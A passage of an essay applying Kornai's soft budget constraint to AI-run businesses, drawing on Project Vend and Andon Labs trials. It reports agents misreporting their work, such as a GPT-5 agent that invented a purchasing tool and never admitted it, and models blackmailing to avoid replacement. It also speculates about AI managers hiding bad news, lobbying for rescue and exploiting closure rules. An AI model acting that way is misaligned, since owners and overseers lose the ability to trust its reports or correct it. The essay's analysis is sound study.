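| AI that is indifferent to both | 0 | 0 | No reason to propose at any level | 0 |
| AI that favours growth and strongly avoids closure | 0.2 | −1 | 0.83 or more | 1.2 |

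An AI manager that favours growth and is indifferent to closure is the worst case for overinvestment. Even the slightest chance of rescue would be enough for it to propose a poor project, and the backer could not deter it by threatening closure. Hungary's bankruptcy law worked partly by making managers personally liable, but this would not deter an AI manager because a court cannot fine a model.

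An AI manager that gains nothing from size has no reason to propose a poor project, however soft its budget. A developer might therefore try to build managers without a drive to expand, which no ministry could do with its directors. But instructions can bring the drive back. An owner who tells an agent to maximize sales or open in ten cities gives it a positive *Bp*, whatever its training. A habit of pleasing people can have the same effect if the people around the agent keep asking for more.

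A manager that strongly wants to avoid closure will propose a poor project only if it is at least 83% sure of rescue. But every manager gets into trouble sometimes, and this one then gains the most from a rescue. If lobbying would raise the chance of rescue by 20 percentage points, it would raise this manager's expected payoff by 0.24 and the indifferent manager's by only 0.04. The manager might exaggerate the harm of closing, hide bad news or make customers more dependent on it. If the lobbying works often enough, *s* rises above 0.83 and the manager will propose poor projects after all. An instruction to keep a service running no matter what could produce this behaviour in a system that otherwise has no preference about its own survival.

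The evidence on which type is realistic is thin and mixed. Andon Labs reported that its agents often tried to enter new markets and gain customers, and that none had refused to be shut down. That resembles the worst case in the table, though an agent told to make a profit would also look for new markets. Mona's shrinking menu suggests a weaker drive to expand. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), however, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. So an AI system can act as if closure would harm it, at least in a contrived scenario designed to provoke that.

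The formula also assumes that the manager knows which projects are poor, but many of the agents in these trials did not. An agent that can't tell a good order from a bad one will propose both, whether or not it has a backer, so its owner needs a better manager more than a harder budget. Expected rescue should matter more as AI managers become more capable, because only a manager that understands its prospects can exploit a backer's willingness to rescue it.

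### Whether the backer can refuse

One advantage that the backer of an AI-run organization has, and that a ministry lacked, is detailed information. The backer can read the whole record of an agent's messages and purchases, while Hungarian officials saw a balance sheet once a year.

Records are useful only if someone reads them accurately, though. Andon Labs could check almost every customer conversation by hand, but it relied on other AI systems to review the rest of the agents' output. Agents also gave false accounts of themselves. One that ran on GPT-5 claimed to use an automatic purchasing tool that did not exist. When an employee warned it that lying could lead to permanent shutdown, it offered to stop using the tool but never admitted inventing it. The owner of such an agent should trust the payment records over the agent's explanations.

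The developer's second advantage is its control of computing power. It can stop an agent at once and use the chips for something else, so it can recover more of its investment than the owner of a half-built steelworks can. It can also replace the manager and keep the business. Andon Labs changed the models behind both Luna and Mona while their shops stayed open, so its threat to dismiss a manager would be believable. But neither advantage recovers money spent on a long lease or a custom-built warehouse, and both disappear if the organization can buy computing from someone else, as a self-funding agent can.

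Refusing more money is harder when the funder depends on the organization's service or takes advice from the same AI systems that run it. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added another agent as chief executive to impose discipline on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%. The chief executive turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some of the leniency had moved from discounts to refunds and credits, much as rescues moved to other channels when governments cut subsidies. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

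This was leniency towards customers, not the rescue of a firm, and many of the approved requests may have been reasonable. But it suggests a risk for a ministry that asks an AI system whether to refinance a business run by a copy of that system. An adviser with no loyalty to the manager will still find the manager's forecast convincing if both overestimate sales for the same reason.

AI-run organizations that share a model could also fail at the same time. Anthropic raised the possibility that many agents built on similar models would go wrong in similar ways. A backer can let one AI-run supplier fail if its rivals can take over the work, but if those rivals use the same model and made the same mistake, they may be unable to take over.

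### If institutions come to need people less

More broadly, the people who now insist on budget discipline could lose the power to do so. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people's wishes. This could happen gradually, without any AI system seizing control.

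Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing AI-run companies and 5% from taxing wages. When one of those companies fails, officials will listen carefully to the others, which may want a guarantee for the whole industry. The citizens who would lose services to pay for the guarantee can still vote, but they can no longer threaten to strike, and their taxes no longer matter much. If officials also rely on AI systems to estimate the cost of a closure, they may not hear a good case for refusing a rescue.

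Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that this kind of failure is unlikely if developers can cheaply make AI systems that do what their designers intend, because people could then have their own AI systems to protect their interests. He worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar case against an earlier version of the argument.

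Greenblatt's reply is persuasive in the case of shareholders, who can tell an AI auditor to look for hidden losses and sell their shares if it finds any. It is less persuasive in the case of taxpayers, who may have no way to act on good advice. Most Hungarians could have worked out that the state was covering firms' losses, but knowing this would not have let them stop it.

The two theories are also in tension. Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on competition, which pushes firms and states to replace people with cheaper AI systems, but competition also closes organizations that lose money. A soft budget constraint would protect an AI-run organization from that pressure, so it could just as well keep surplus human workers as get rid of them. The two arguments fit together only if competition first makes AI-run organizations indispensable and backers then protect them. This is possible, and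 Korea's chaebols went through something similar, but no AI-run organization is anywhere near indispensable.

### Signs to watch for, and what could be done

Full-cost accounts would reveal the most for the least effort. The owner charges the business for everything it uses, including computing, staff time and rent, at the price an outsider would pay. Any further support from the owner then has to be given openly. ccm-design-engineer's *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* indicates that the simulation already charges agents for the text they produce, so deliberating at length costs them money.

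These accounts can make a sound business look bad. Computing prices have been falling, so a business that loses money at today's prices may be profitable in two years. If the parent's chips would otherwise sit idle, the cost of using them is also well below the market price. The accounts also leave out what the parent learns from the business. The parent could pay the business a fixed fee for its data, provided that it sets the fee before it sees the losses.

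Under a closure rule set in advance, a business would close if, for example, it could not pay its bills for 60 days. Vending-Bench has such a rule, but in the failed run described earlier, the agent misread it and gave up too soon. A more capable agent might exploit the wording, for example by paying its bills with money from selling credit for goods it will never be able to deliver, as one of the Andon Labs agents did when it offered a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. A strict rule will also close some businesses just before they recover.

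Somebody other than the manager has to enforce the rule. Luna, an AI store manager, wrote an attendance policy for the shop and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs prompted it to look up its own rules. The parent is also a poor enforcer if it is tempted to bail the business out. A separate trustee could hold the business's money and the right to cut off its computing, though the parent might still set up a new business with the same agent and customers the next day.

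Outside funders can help impose budget discipline because they lose their own money if the business fails. A developer could require an AI-run business to raise part of its funds from lenders who have no claim on the developer. If lenders refuse or ask for a very high interest rate, they probably expect losses and no rescue. But a low rate may reflect either a good business or a belief that the developer will cover its debts. Luna applied for credit in its first weeks, and any lender who looked into the shop would have noticed that Andon Labs owned all of it. Investors caught up in a boom may also fund a bad business without expecting a rescue.

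The last remedy is to make Kornai's growth test a rule, so that a business may expand only with money it has earned. This rule would have kept Project Vend in San Francisco until its first machine was reliably profitable. It directly limits overinvestment, even by a manager that is indifferent to closure. But a parent can get around the rule by undercharging the business for computing, which creates earnings on paper, so the rule works only if the accounts include the full cost. A manager can also raise this year's earnings by neglecting maintenance, as Britain's railway did when its investment money ran short.

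The rule would also stop many good young companies, which usually lose money while they grow. To allow for that, an owner could fund growth in stages and write down beforehand which results would end the funding, such as fewer than 200 sales a day after a year. If the owner keeps funding the company despite such results, the budget constraint is probably soft. The owner may sometimes have a good reason to continue, such as a flood that closed the shop for three months. After a third such exception, it would be sensible to ask the manager whether it expects to need another.
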